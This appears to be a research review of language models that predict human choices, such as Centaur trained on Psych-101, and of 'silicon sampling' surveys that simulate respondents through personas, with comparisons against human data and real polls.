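If the model gives the participant's choice a probability of 0.8, that choice adds 0.22 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. If 70% of people in the same position press J, the sum is lowest on average when the model gives J a probability of 0.7. Training therefore rewards the model for learning how much people vary as well as what most of them do.

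Researchers use the same quantity, the negative log-likelihood, to score the model on data they held back from training, with lower scores being better. They may hold back some participants from each experiment or hold back whole experiments. New experiments are the harder test, because a model can do well on new participants by learning what people usually do in a familiar experiment.

### Centaur

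Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments cover gambles, memory, planning, learning categories and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained additional ones, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's. Training took about five days on one processor.

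They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama without this training and with 14 established models, including prospect theory and several formulas for learning from rewards. They also tested Centaur on experiments not in Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Established model |
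|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The scores in the first row mean that Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the established models. Centaur did better than the established model in all but one experiment. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

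The new experiments also differ in how far they depart from Psych-101. Psych-101 contains bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, so using three options was a modest change. It has no logical reasoning tasks, although it includes probabilistic and causal reasoning.

The comparison with established models was somewhat uneven, because Binz and colleagues fitted each of those models with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could pick up differences between people from their earlier choices in the prompt. The established models therefore treated a cautious person and a gambler as having the same attitude to risk. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant.

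A later test with many more experiments supports the claim that Centaur's training carries over to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in a dataset, Psych-201. Centaur's fit was better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data.

The usual training of chat models had the opposite effect. Instruction-tuned models fit people's responses worse than the same models before that training, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and models trained to reason did worse by 0.14. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer models predicted people better before this stage. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human biases models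 learned from text.

### Prediction without an explanation

Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms and rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. A model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if its training data contained it.

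Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that systems can produce the same behaviour in very different ways. They gave other language models information about the planning task without training them on it. Some came close to Centaur's fit, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

Binz and colleagues show how Centaur can help researchers find a theory, though they accept that it is not yet one itself. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated as good or bad. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used the participants' choices to propose a rule: people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

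This rule fit the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A weighted average of the number of good ratings and the reliability of the experts fit the choices as well as Centaur did, and it is a readable formula that gives each product a score. Centaur's predictions showed that the first rule was missing something predictable, but they did not supply the new formula.

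### Shortcuts in the sequence of choices

Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's past choices that hold whatever the task is. For example, a person who has pressed the same key five times in a row may well press it again. When Xie and Zhu removed the task from Centaur's input, it still predicted choices better than established models. When they removed the past choices in other tasks, it predicted worse than those models.

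Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts in three ways for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always output J. With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still did better than the established models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it did better on two. But its predictions were always best with the original prompt, so it was using some of the information that the researchers removed.

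Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions, but its response to the instruction to output J is weak evidence for this. The participants never received that instruction, and the rest of the text records their real choices, so a good predictor of those participants should ignore the instruction. Even with the instructions removed, the text still described what participants saw and what happened after each choice, which reveals much about the task.

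Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed the information in smaller steps. They trained models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. In one version of the prompt, they replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points". They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

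$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the score for giving every option the same probability. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.49 with the full prompt and 0.59 with the changed prompt keeps half of its advantage over guessing.

| Prompt | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
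| Without the task instructions | 84% |
| Also with placeholders for what participants saw and were told | −12% |
| Little more than the past choices | −26% |

These models' predictions depended far more on the details of each trial than on the instructions. Past choices alone were not enough on average, although Oh and Gobet confirm that they were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined. Both sides may be right about different tasks.

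The negative scores may exaggerate how much the models depend on the missing details. A model without those details could still score zero by giving each option the same probability. A score below zero means that the model gave high probabilities to wrong answers, perhaps because the placeholders were unlike anything in its training.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, the trials were independent, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In a task where each new offer of money depended on the previous answer, shuffling changed the predictions. We would not expect this difference from a model that relied only on recent key presses.

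### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

A model that accurately predicts a person's next choice may still fail to simulate that person for a whole session. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. One pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and then their chances swap. The participant plays the better machine from the start, notices the change and switches in round 56. The rule "they will do the same as last time" correctly predicts every choice after the first except the switch, which is 98 out of 99. But a simulated participant who followed this rule would never switch.

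Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task like this by adding its own choices and their results to the prompt. Centaur often adapted weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama without Centaur's training was worse at predicting the next choice but switched more like the simulated learner the researchers used for comparison.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur act alone, with better results. In a bandit task, its average reward was 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues used the same type of task but looked at other features of the behaviour. People explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn. Centaur did not, although the experiment was in its training data. So a simulation can match people's average reward without matching the pattern of choices behind it.

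Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Participants must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. An established model did better than Centaur both at predicting the next choice and at acting alone.

### How much size matters

Centaur does not need to be so large to predict choices in experiments it was trained on. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion weights. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants if they trained enough additional weights.

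They then compared eight models trained with identical settings. On Psych-101, the best scored 0.509, the reproduction of Centaur 0.524, and the worst 0.537. Fine-tuning improved scores by 0.188 on average, while using the largest model in a family instead of the smallest improved them by only about a further 0.02.

More participants would probably not help much either. Each time the researchers doubled the training data, the largest model's score improved by less, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last. They think the models may be close to the limit set by the randomness in people's choices. If so, a small model could show how much room an explicit theory has to improve. But the limit might also come from the training method, and their experiments can't separate the two.

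Size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were not in the training data, where the same eight models scored from 0.788 to 1.033 and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights and no behavioural training scored 0.869. Only three of the 14 trained models beat it on these experiments, although all 14 had beaten it on Psych-101. Training a small model on many choices therefore makes it good at familiar experiments, but may leave it worse at new ones than a larger model without that training.

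### Training with rewards for written reasoning

Centaur gives a probability for each choice but no reason for it. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before making a prediction. They used choices13k, the dataset of gambles on which Liu and colleagues found that untuned models expected people to be more rational than they are. In one problem, people choose between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92.

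The researchers started with a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. For each problem, it wrote 12 answers, each with reasoning and a prediction of how many people would choose each option. The main reward for an answer was

$$\text{reward} = 1 - |\text{predicted share} - \text{actual share}|$$

If 71% of people take the gamble and an answer predicts 60%, the reward is 0.89. The training method, reinforcement learning, made answers more likely if their reward was above the average for the 12 answers and less likely if it was below. It rewarded accurate predictions, with small bonuses for format, so nobody had to judge the reasoning.

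On 1,462 new problems, the typical error was about 12 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning in Centaur's style did equally well. The typical error was about 11 points for a specialised neural network from earlier work and about 14 for a version of prospect theory extended with neural networks.

Reinforcement learning added written reasoning and needed much more computation, but it made the predictions neither better nor worse. The model learned to mention psychological factors and biases more often. When the researchers replaced people's choices with those of a simulated chooser who always maximised expected value, the reasoning changed to fit the new choices. This change is better evidence that the reasoning reflects the data than plausible wording alone would be.

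Even so, the model describes people only as a group. If 71% of people take a gamble, 71% may always take it while the rest never do, or everyone may take it 71% of the time. The reward is the same in both cases, so the model cannot learn from training which is true.

### Whether any of this recovers preferences

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes an experiment that starts from a known preference. Its researchers took Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained it to choose between investments according to the formula

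$$V = \mu - \beta^*(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta^*$ is the strength of risk aversion. They trained one copy of the model with a $\beta^*$ of 0.0001, which means near indifference to risk, and another with a $\beta^*$ of 0.0045, which means more caution.

For example, suppose one investment has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 40%. With the lower $\beta^*$, their values are 4.99 and 7.83, so the riskier investment is better. With the higher $\beta^*$, their values are 4.44 and 0.51, so the safer one is better.

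For each pair of investments, the formula gives the odds with which the model should choose A over B. The training adjusted the model's weights to bring the scores of its answer tokens closer to those odds:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\Delta z_m - \kappa\,[V_A - V_B]_m\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta z_m$ is the difference between the model's scores for A and B in pair $m$, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly a difference in value should affect the choice.

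The researchers then estimated each model's aversion to risk from pairs not used in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, compared with about 0.009 before training. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three reported standard errors from its target. These errors are small compared with the difference between the two targets, so the training clearly gave the models different attitudes to risk.

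This shows that a language model's weights can hold a particular preference and that researchers can recover it. But the researchers chose the preference, gave the model the exact odds and checked the result with the same formula. With real people, a model gets only one noisy answer at a time, and nobody knows the right formula.

Centaur was trained on the combined choices of about 60,000 people, so its training gave it no single preference that researchers could recover. It can estimate a particular participant's preferences only from that person's earlier choices in the prompt, as in Kim and colleagues' investment task. Namazova and colleagues had Centaur predict the choices of a simulated learner with known parameters, but they tested only its predictions, not whether it had recovered the parameters.

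Describing the participants did not help much either. When Binz and colleagues (2026) added available details such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompts, the fit to individual responses changed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

Researchers also cannot use these data to test whether a recovered preference would carry over to new situations. As Oh and Gobet point out, neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person from one experiment to another. A model might learn that someone is cautious with gambles, but the datasets contain no record of how that person responded to other kinds of risk.

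## Simulating a population by describing its members

Silicon sampling relies on the kind of personal details that hardly helped Binz and colleagues predict individual responses. It could still work, because to match a population the model only has to produce the right mix of answers for each kind of person, not predict each person's answers.

### From a census table to a simulated poll

A researcher first draws a set of profiles from a census or survey. Each lists facts about one person, such as age, sex, education and party. The researcher then writes each profile out as a persona and adds the question, often as an unfinished sentence. This is an invented example for the American election of 2016:

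> I am a 52-year-old woman from Ohio. I finished high school and go to church most weeks. My views are moderate, and I lean towards the Democrats. In November 2016 I voted for

The model continues the text. The researcher can record the name it produces as this persona's vote, or take the probabilities the model gives the two candidates' names and rescale them to add up to 100%. If "Clinton" has a probability of 0.45 and "Trump" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, the persona counts as 60% of a Clinton vote and 40% of a Trump vote.

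After repeating this for every profile, the researcher weights the profiles to match the population and adds up the answers:

$$\hat{P}(v) = \sum_b P_{\text{model}}(v \mid b)\; P_{\text{population}}(b)$$

Here $v$ is an answer and $b$ is a background. Only the first factor comes from the model. Suppose 60% of a town's adults are under 50, and the model gives a 70% probability of support for a new bus lane under younger personas and 40% under older ones. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 58%. If the same model, given no persona, wrote like someone under 50 nine times out of ten, the estimate would be 67%. Taking the mix of backgrounds from real data removes this error.

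Most researchers ask a simulated person one question at a time, starting a fresh conversation for each. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) reviewed 75 preprints from 2023 to mid-2026 and found that 66 used this method, while 17 requested many answers at once (eight did both). They tested both methods by giving GPT-5.4 the profiles of 2,012 people in Singapore and simulating each person 30 times. Asking the questions separately took about 335 hours of computing and cost $604. Asking them all at once took 50 hours and cost $302, and the answers were at least as close to the human ones.

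Asking each question separately also has a statistical drawback, which Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) describe in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Among simulated people who share a persona, each person's answer on abortion is independent of their answer on religion.

### GPT-3 and the American voter

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. Researchers often treated bias as a uniform property of a model, such as a general lean to the left. Argyle and colleagues argued that the bias of OpenAI's GPT-3 was fine-grained, so that the right description of a person would bring out the attitudes of people like that. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and set four criteria for it:

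- readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones;
- readers can infer the persona's background from the answers;
- the answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content;
- ideas, backgrounds and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

A convincing stereotype could meet every criterion except the last, called pattern correspondence, because readers may share the stereotype. Pattern correspondence therefore matters most for estimating what a population thinks.

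In their first study, the researchers had GPT-3 take on the backgrounds of real survey respondents and list words to describe Democrats and Republicans. They then showed 2,873 people a mix of these lists and the respondents' own. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans.

The second study used respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 received each person's background, including party and ideology, and predicted their vote.

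| Election | Republican share among respondents | Republican share according to GPT-3 | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so it did not include the result. The model matched more individual votes for 2020 than for any other election tested, but its error in the overall vote share was also the largest, at 6 points. Party affiliation probably explains much of its success with individual votes. A rule that assigned every Republican's vote to the Republican candidate and every Democrat's to the Democrat would also be right most of the time. That rule cannot predict the votes of independents who lean to neither party, and GPT-3's predictions were much weaker for them too.

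The third study gave GPT-3 all but one of a person's answers to 11 items from the 2016 survey and had it predict the missing one. The researchers then measured how strongly each pair of items was related, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the human answers and in GPT-3's. The two values differed by 0.05 on average. A later recalculation in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of relationships.

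Several of the same researchers have since put more emphasis on checking the models' output. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) advises social scientists to focus on inference about real people and to validate what the models produce.

### Four premises

The argument for silicon sampling rests on four premises:

1. The training text contains the opinions of the group in question.
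2. In training, the model has learned how opinions vary with people's backgrounds.
3. A persona brings out the opinions that belong to that background.
4. The model's answers occur as often as they do in what it has learned.

The estimate can go wrong if any one of them fails, and a wrong total does not reveal which one it was.

### Whose opinions the text contains

People of every background write online, but not in equal amounts. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked at what models answer by default, without a persona. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared the answer probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score for one question is

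$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models. Models trained only on internet text came closest to people with low incomes, people with moderate views, and Protestants and Catholics. The researchers suggest that these models learned from similar pools of writers. All nine models did poorly for people aged 65 and over and for widowed people.

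Training on human feedback changed which income group the model matched better. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.80 for people earning less than $30,000 and 0.78 for those earning $100,000 or more. The later text-davinci-003, which had it, scored 0.69 and 0.71. It matched both groups less closely than davinci did, but its score fell less for the higher earners.

A model may have learned a group's opinions without expressing them by default, so its default answers are only indirect evidence about the training text. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also tried personas for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and counted the description that worked best for each question. Most models improved a little, but the gaps between groups remained. Either the training text contained too little about some groups or the personas failed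 to elicit what the models had learned, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Instruction tuning can make a model's responses less like people's, as Binz and colleagues' tests on psychological experiments also showed. With open models, researchers can avoid this by using the version from before instruction tuning. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares how well both versions of six open models simulate attitudes.

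### How opinions go together

A model might accurately predict how popular each opinion is without accurately predicting which opinions the same people hold. The third GPT-3 study is evidence that GPT-3 can do both to some extent, but its prompts included most of a person's answers. Kumagae and Kaneko gave six recent models a harder test. Each simulated person answered 100 questions, and the prompts included a few demographic facts and at most three of that simulated person's earlier answers.

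For each real person, the researchers then measured the distance to the most similar simulated person and to the most similar other real person. Their score is the ratio of the first distance to the second, taken at the 95th percentile so that it reflects the people the simulation represents worst. A second sample of real people would score about 1, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey, US | American National Election Studies |
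|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with the share of each answer corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the human share of each answer | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Draws that also reproduce the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The independent draws don't account for which opinions go together, yet they beat all six models. The comparison favours the draws, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. More reasoning or a larger model brought some scores close to or below those of the independent draws. The second row is the most informative about what the models have learned. Once the researchers corrected the answer shares, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so they had learned something about how opinions combine, but less than a standard statistical program extracts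 from the survey itself.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reproduced average opinions in Singapore moderately well, but its overall pattern of which answers went together bore little resemblance to the human one.

### What a persona brings out

Countries are a useful test of personas because their opinions differ widely. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model made by Anthropic 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved towards those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian,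 Chinese or Turkish did not move the answers towards those of people in Russia, China or Turkey.

Naming a country in the prompt can move a model's answer in the right direction but much too far. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians say it is unacceptable. The model's probability for that answer was 0.8% by default and 73.9% with Russia in the prompt, so the error grew from 30 percentage points to 43. The probability of "morally acceptable" was 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians choose it. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which suggests that the prompt had brought out a stereotype of Russians rather than the range of their opinions.

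Naming the country still helps in more recent work. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied widely between questions. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries.

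Personas for groups within a country have similar problems. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American policy survey. They found weak results for subgroups, although advocates often present subgroup results as a strength of the method. They also doubt the reasoning behind the models' answers. A later section covers errors about particular groups.

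### From what the model has learned to what it answers

A model that has learned the right distribution may still not answer in line with it. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, including for approval of President Biden. Silicon samples from such a model consist almost entirely of a group's most common answer.

The format of the question can also override its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. Every model substantially favoured or avoided the option labelled "A", and the smaller ones often chose it almost regardless of the question. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" made GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

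Pollsters correct for such effects by shuffling the options, so the researchers did the same and averaged the results. The answers of models without instruction tuning were then split almost evenly on every question. We would expect this if the models chose by label, because a model that picks "A" 80% of the time whatever it stands for will give each of two answers 50% of the time on average. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were no closer to the census overall. Even GPT-4, the model closest to the census, was nearer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

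This gives a different explanation for whose opinions models seem to express. A model that splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. In the surveys Santurkar and colleagues used, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics were the most evenly divided groups in their demographic categories, while people over 65 and the widowed were among the least. The models' apparent agreement with certain groups may therefore depend more on how evenly those groups are divided than on the training text.

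The result is less damaging to silicon sampling because the models had no persona, and a question such as "What is your sex?" has no correct answer without one. But a persona does not necessarily remove the effect of order, which was still strong when Abdel Haq and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer as an adult American and choose between life stories. Kumagae and Kaneko shuffle the questions, the facts in the persona, and any options that have no natural order. Shuffling prevents a bias towards one position from favouring a particular answer, but it cannot recover information lost to that bias.

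Some researchers avoid using answer probabilities. Stanford University (2025) describes work by Meister and colleagues, who found that these probabilities were not very similar to the distributions of human answers. The models came closer when the researchers asked them to state the likely distribution, or to give the answers of 30 people at once. A model may therefore have learned more about a group than its single answers show.

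Another method lets the model answer in its own words, then places each answer on a scale by comparing its meaning with reference statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that the software firm PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive tried this on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The method's ranking of products by how likely people were to buy them reached about 90% of the reliability people show when asked twice. Ranking products is easier than estimating how many people would buy each one.

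### Repeatable and wrong

A simulated poll should also give the same result when repeated. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies from 2016 to 2020. But small changes in the prompt's wording changed the distribution of ratings, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. The simulated ratings also varied less than people's ratings, and their statistical relationships with background were different.

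Researchers can now avoid part of this instability by requesting a dated version of a model, as Cummins did. Sensitivity to wording is harder to avoid, and Shor and colleagues still found severe cases of it in 2026.

*Consistently Wrong*, from the research centre CRC TRR 190 (2026), describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested both repeatability and accuracy. They ran a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a new sample of people recruited online. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and compared 123 variables. The consistency figures below show how often results held from one wave to the next.

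| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Model generates respondents in one batch | 0.59 |
| Model builds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Model first creates varied personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

By this measure, the best method was almost as repeatable as a human survey. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability. Demographics and broad preferences were the most stable, while product perceptions and the relationships between variables were much less stable.

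A synthetic survey can give the same wrong answer twice because the language model has the same fixed errors each time, and a client could easily mistake that consistency for quality. Generating more respondents makes the estimate more precise but not more correct. Repeating a human survey mainly guards against chance in who takes part, and it also leaves in place any errors that affect every wave. The study covers one product category and drew its human samples from an online panel, so it measures the distance from that panel, not the general public.

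### Hundreds of reasonable settings

Anyone who makes a silicon sample has to choose a model, a prompt, the facts in the persona and how random the answers should be. Cummins tested how much these decisions matter, using the answers of 85 people to two psychological scales. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins tried 252 combinations of nine models, several levels of randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of personal information and three ways of grouping the questions.

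Among the 85 people, the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with detailed personas, questions asked one at a time and a temperature (randomness setting) of 1. Changing only the temperature gave a correlation of 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could therefore choose defensible settings and report that the two attitudes are positively related, unrelated or negatively related.

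The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split these people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from a human half by 0.26, so the average setting was about as good as a very small human sample. But the setting that most often beat the human halves used no personal information, which raises doubts about a method that works by describing people.

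Success on one measure also did not reliably predict success on another. Settings that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to reproduce the correlation between the scales less accurately. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

Cummins then reran the third GPT-3 study with 66 combinations of settings and 500 of the survey's respondents. In 13 of the combinations, refusals and other unusable answers left too little data. In the other 53, the correlation between the human and simulated relationships ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original result of 0.72 was better than most of these. The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full information, but with comparable settings the same model had been among the worse performers at finding the correlation between the two scales in the first study.

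To limit this freedom, Cummins advises researchers to decide in advance what the sample must get right, choose the settings on one part of the human data and test them on the rest. This worked for the election survey, where the chosen settings scored 0.88 on the first half of the respondents and 0.80 on the second. It failed with the 85 people, where the chosen settings gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, almost exactly the human 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the human correlation was 0.357.

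The check needs a fairly large number of human answers, and Cummins asks why researchers who have to collect those answers anyway would not just survey people. The problem is greatest for hard-to-reach groups, where a simulation would save the most effort but researchers have the fewest answers to test it against.

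## How close simulated polls come to real ones

A silicon sample saves researchers work only if its results are close enough to a real survey's. Several organisations compared the two in 2026, and after the American midterm elections in November they could check the simulated results against vote counts as well as polls.

### Measuring opinion and forecasting a count

A poll measures current opinion, such as the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today. An election forecast predicts a later count of ballots. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a post written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues that these are very different tasks. A forecaster can use any method that works and doesn't need to talk to anyone. Some experts predict elections from presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency. A poll is a measurement, so it has to be tied to something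 that already exists.

Recht describes language models as excellent at prediction and doubts only that they can measure opinion. When a pollster interviews 1,000 people, the result depends on what those people think, whereas the answers a model gives under 1,000 personas depend on its training text and prompts. A simulated poll can therefore be treated as a forecast, either of an election or of what a real poll would find, and researchers can check it against the actual result.

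Real polls involve a good deal of modelling too. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Pollsters have to correct for who answers, and the corrections can be wrong. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, cites New Hampshire's Democratic primary for the Senate, which Chris Pappas won by 32 points after one university's poll had shown a lead of 13. But new interviews can still pick up a change of opinion from last week, which a language model can't do unless someone gives it the news.

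### The Pew Research Center's experiment

Pew compared AI-generated answers with real polls, giving the models profiles of the people to simulate. It examined overall accuracy, answers to questions about current events, how the simulated people expressed certainty and factual knowledge, how diverse their opinions were, and how the results varied between models.

Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated polls matched real ones poorly overall, and especially poorly for groups such as Republicans and Black adults. The simulated people also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. This last error affects the overall percentages as well as the spread of answers.

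Recht asks which of Pew's two samples we should believe, since the human answers come from an online panel that has its own problems. Mercer and Lau could measure the errors of such panels because most of their benchmarks came from government data. But there is no official record of what people think about capitalism or tariffs, so the best available measure of a simulation's error is usually its distance from a good human poll.

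Pew Research Center relies on human respondents and says it does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

### Verasight's tests with written personas

The survey firm Verasight has published a series of more detailed tests. It sells surveys of its own panel of people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly. But it publishes its prompts and question wording, which makes its tests easier to repeat.

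In the first test, the researchers wrote a persona for each of 1,500 real respondents and had GPT-4o-mini answer three questions. Its figure for approval of President Trump was about four points off. But about 20% of the respondents who disapproved of Trump approved of him in the simulation, and errors for some small groups reached 30 points. Across all the models in the report, errors on Trump approval and voting intention ranged from 4 to 23 points, according to FlowingData, a website about statistics. The third question, a less familiar one, asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. GPT-4o-mini got the more popular answer wrong and produced almost no "don't know" responses.

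The researchers then gave the model more information, including each person's turnout history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. They also switched to GPT-5 and had it reason step by step. The full set of additions improved the estimate of voting intention the most, but made the estimate of Trump approval worse. An ordinary regression learns from data how much weight to give each fact about a person, whereas a language model already has its own associations with each fact, which may be wrong for the question.

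*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes a larger test that also covered topics other than politics. Outside researchers submitted questions, 2,000 American adults answered them, and GPT-5.2 answered as each of these adults. Across 52 questions that allowed one answer, the mean absolute error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. It was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

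| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests? | 2.5 |
| Is capitalism working for the average American? | 3.4 |
| Would you like to visit a "Trump Land" theme park? | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine? | 5.3 |
| Is customer service getting better or worse? | 27 |
| Are workers who know AI less likely to lose their jobs? | 29 |
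| Have you experienced inadequate medical care? | 30 |
| Do employers respect online degrees as much as others? | 33 |

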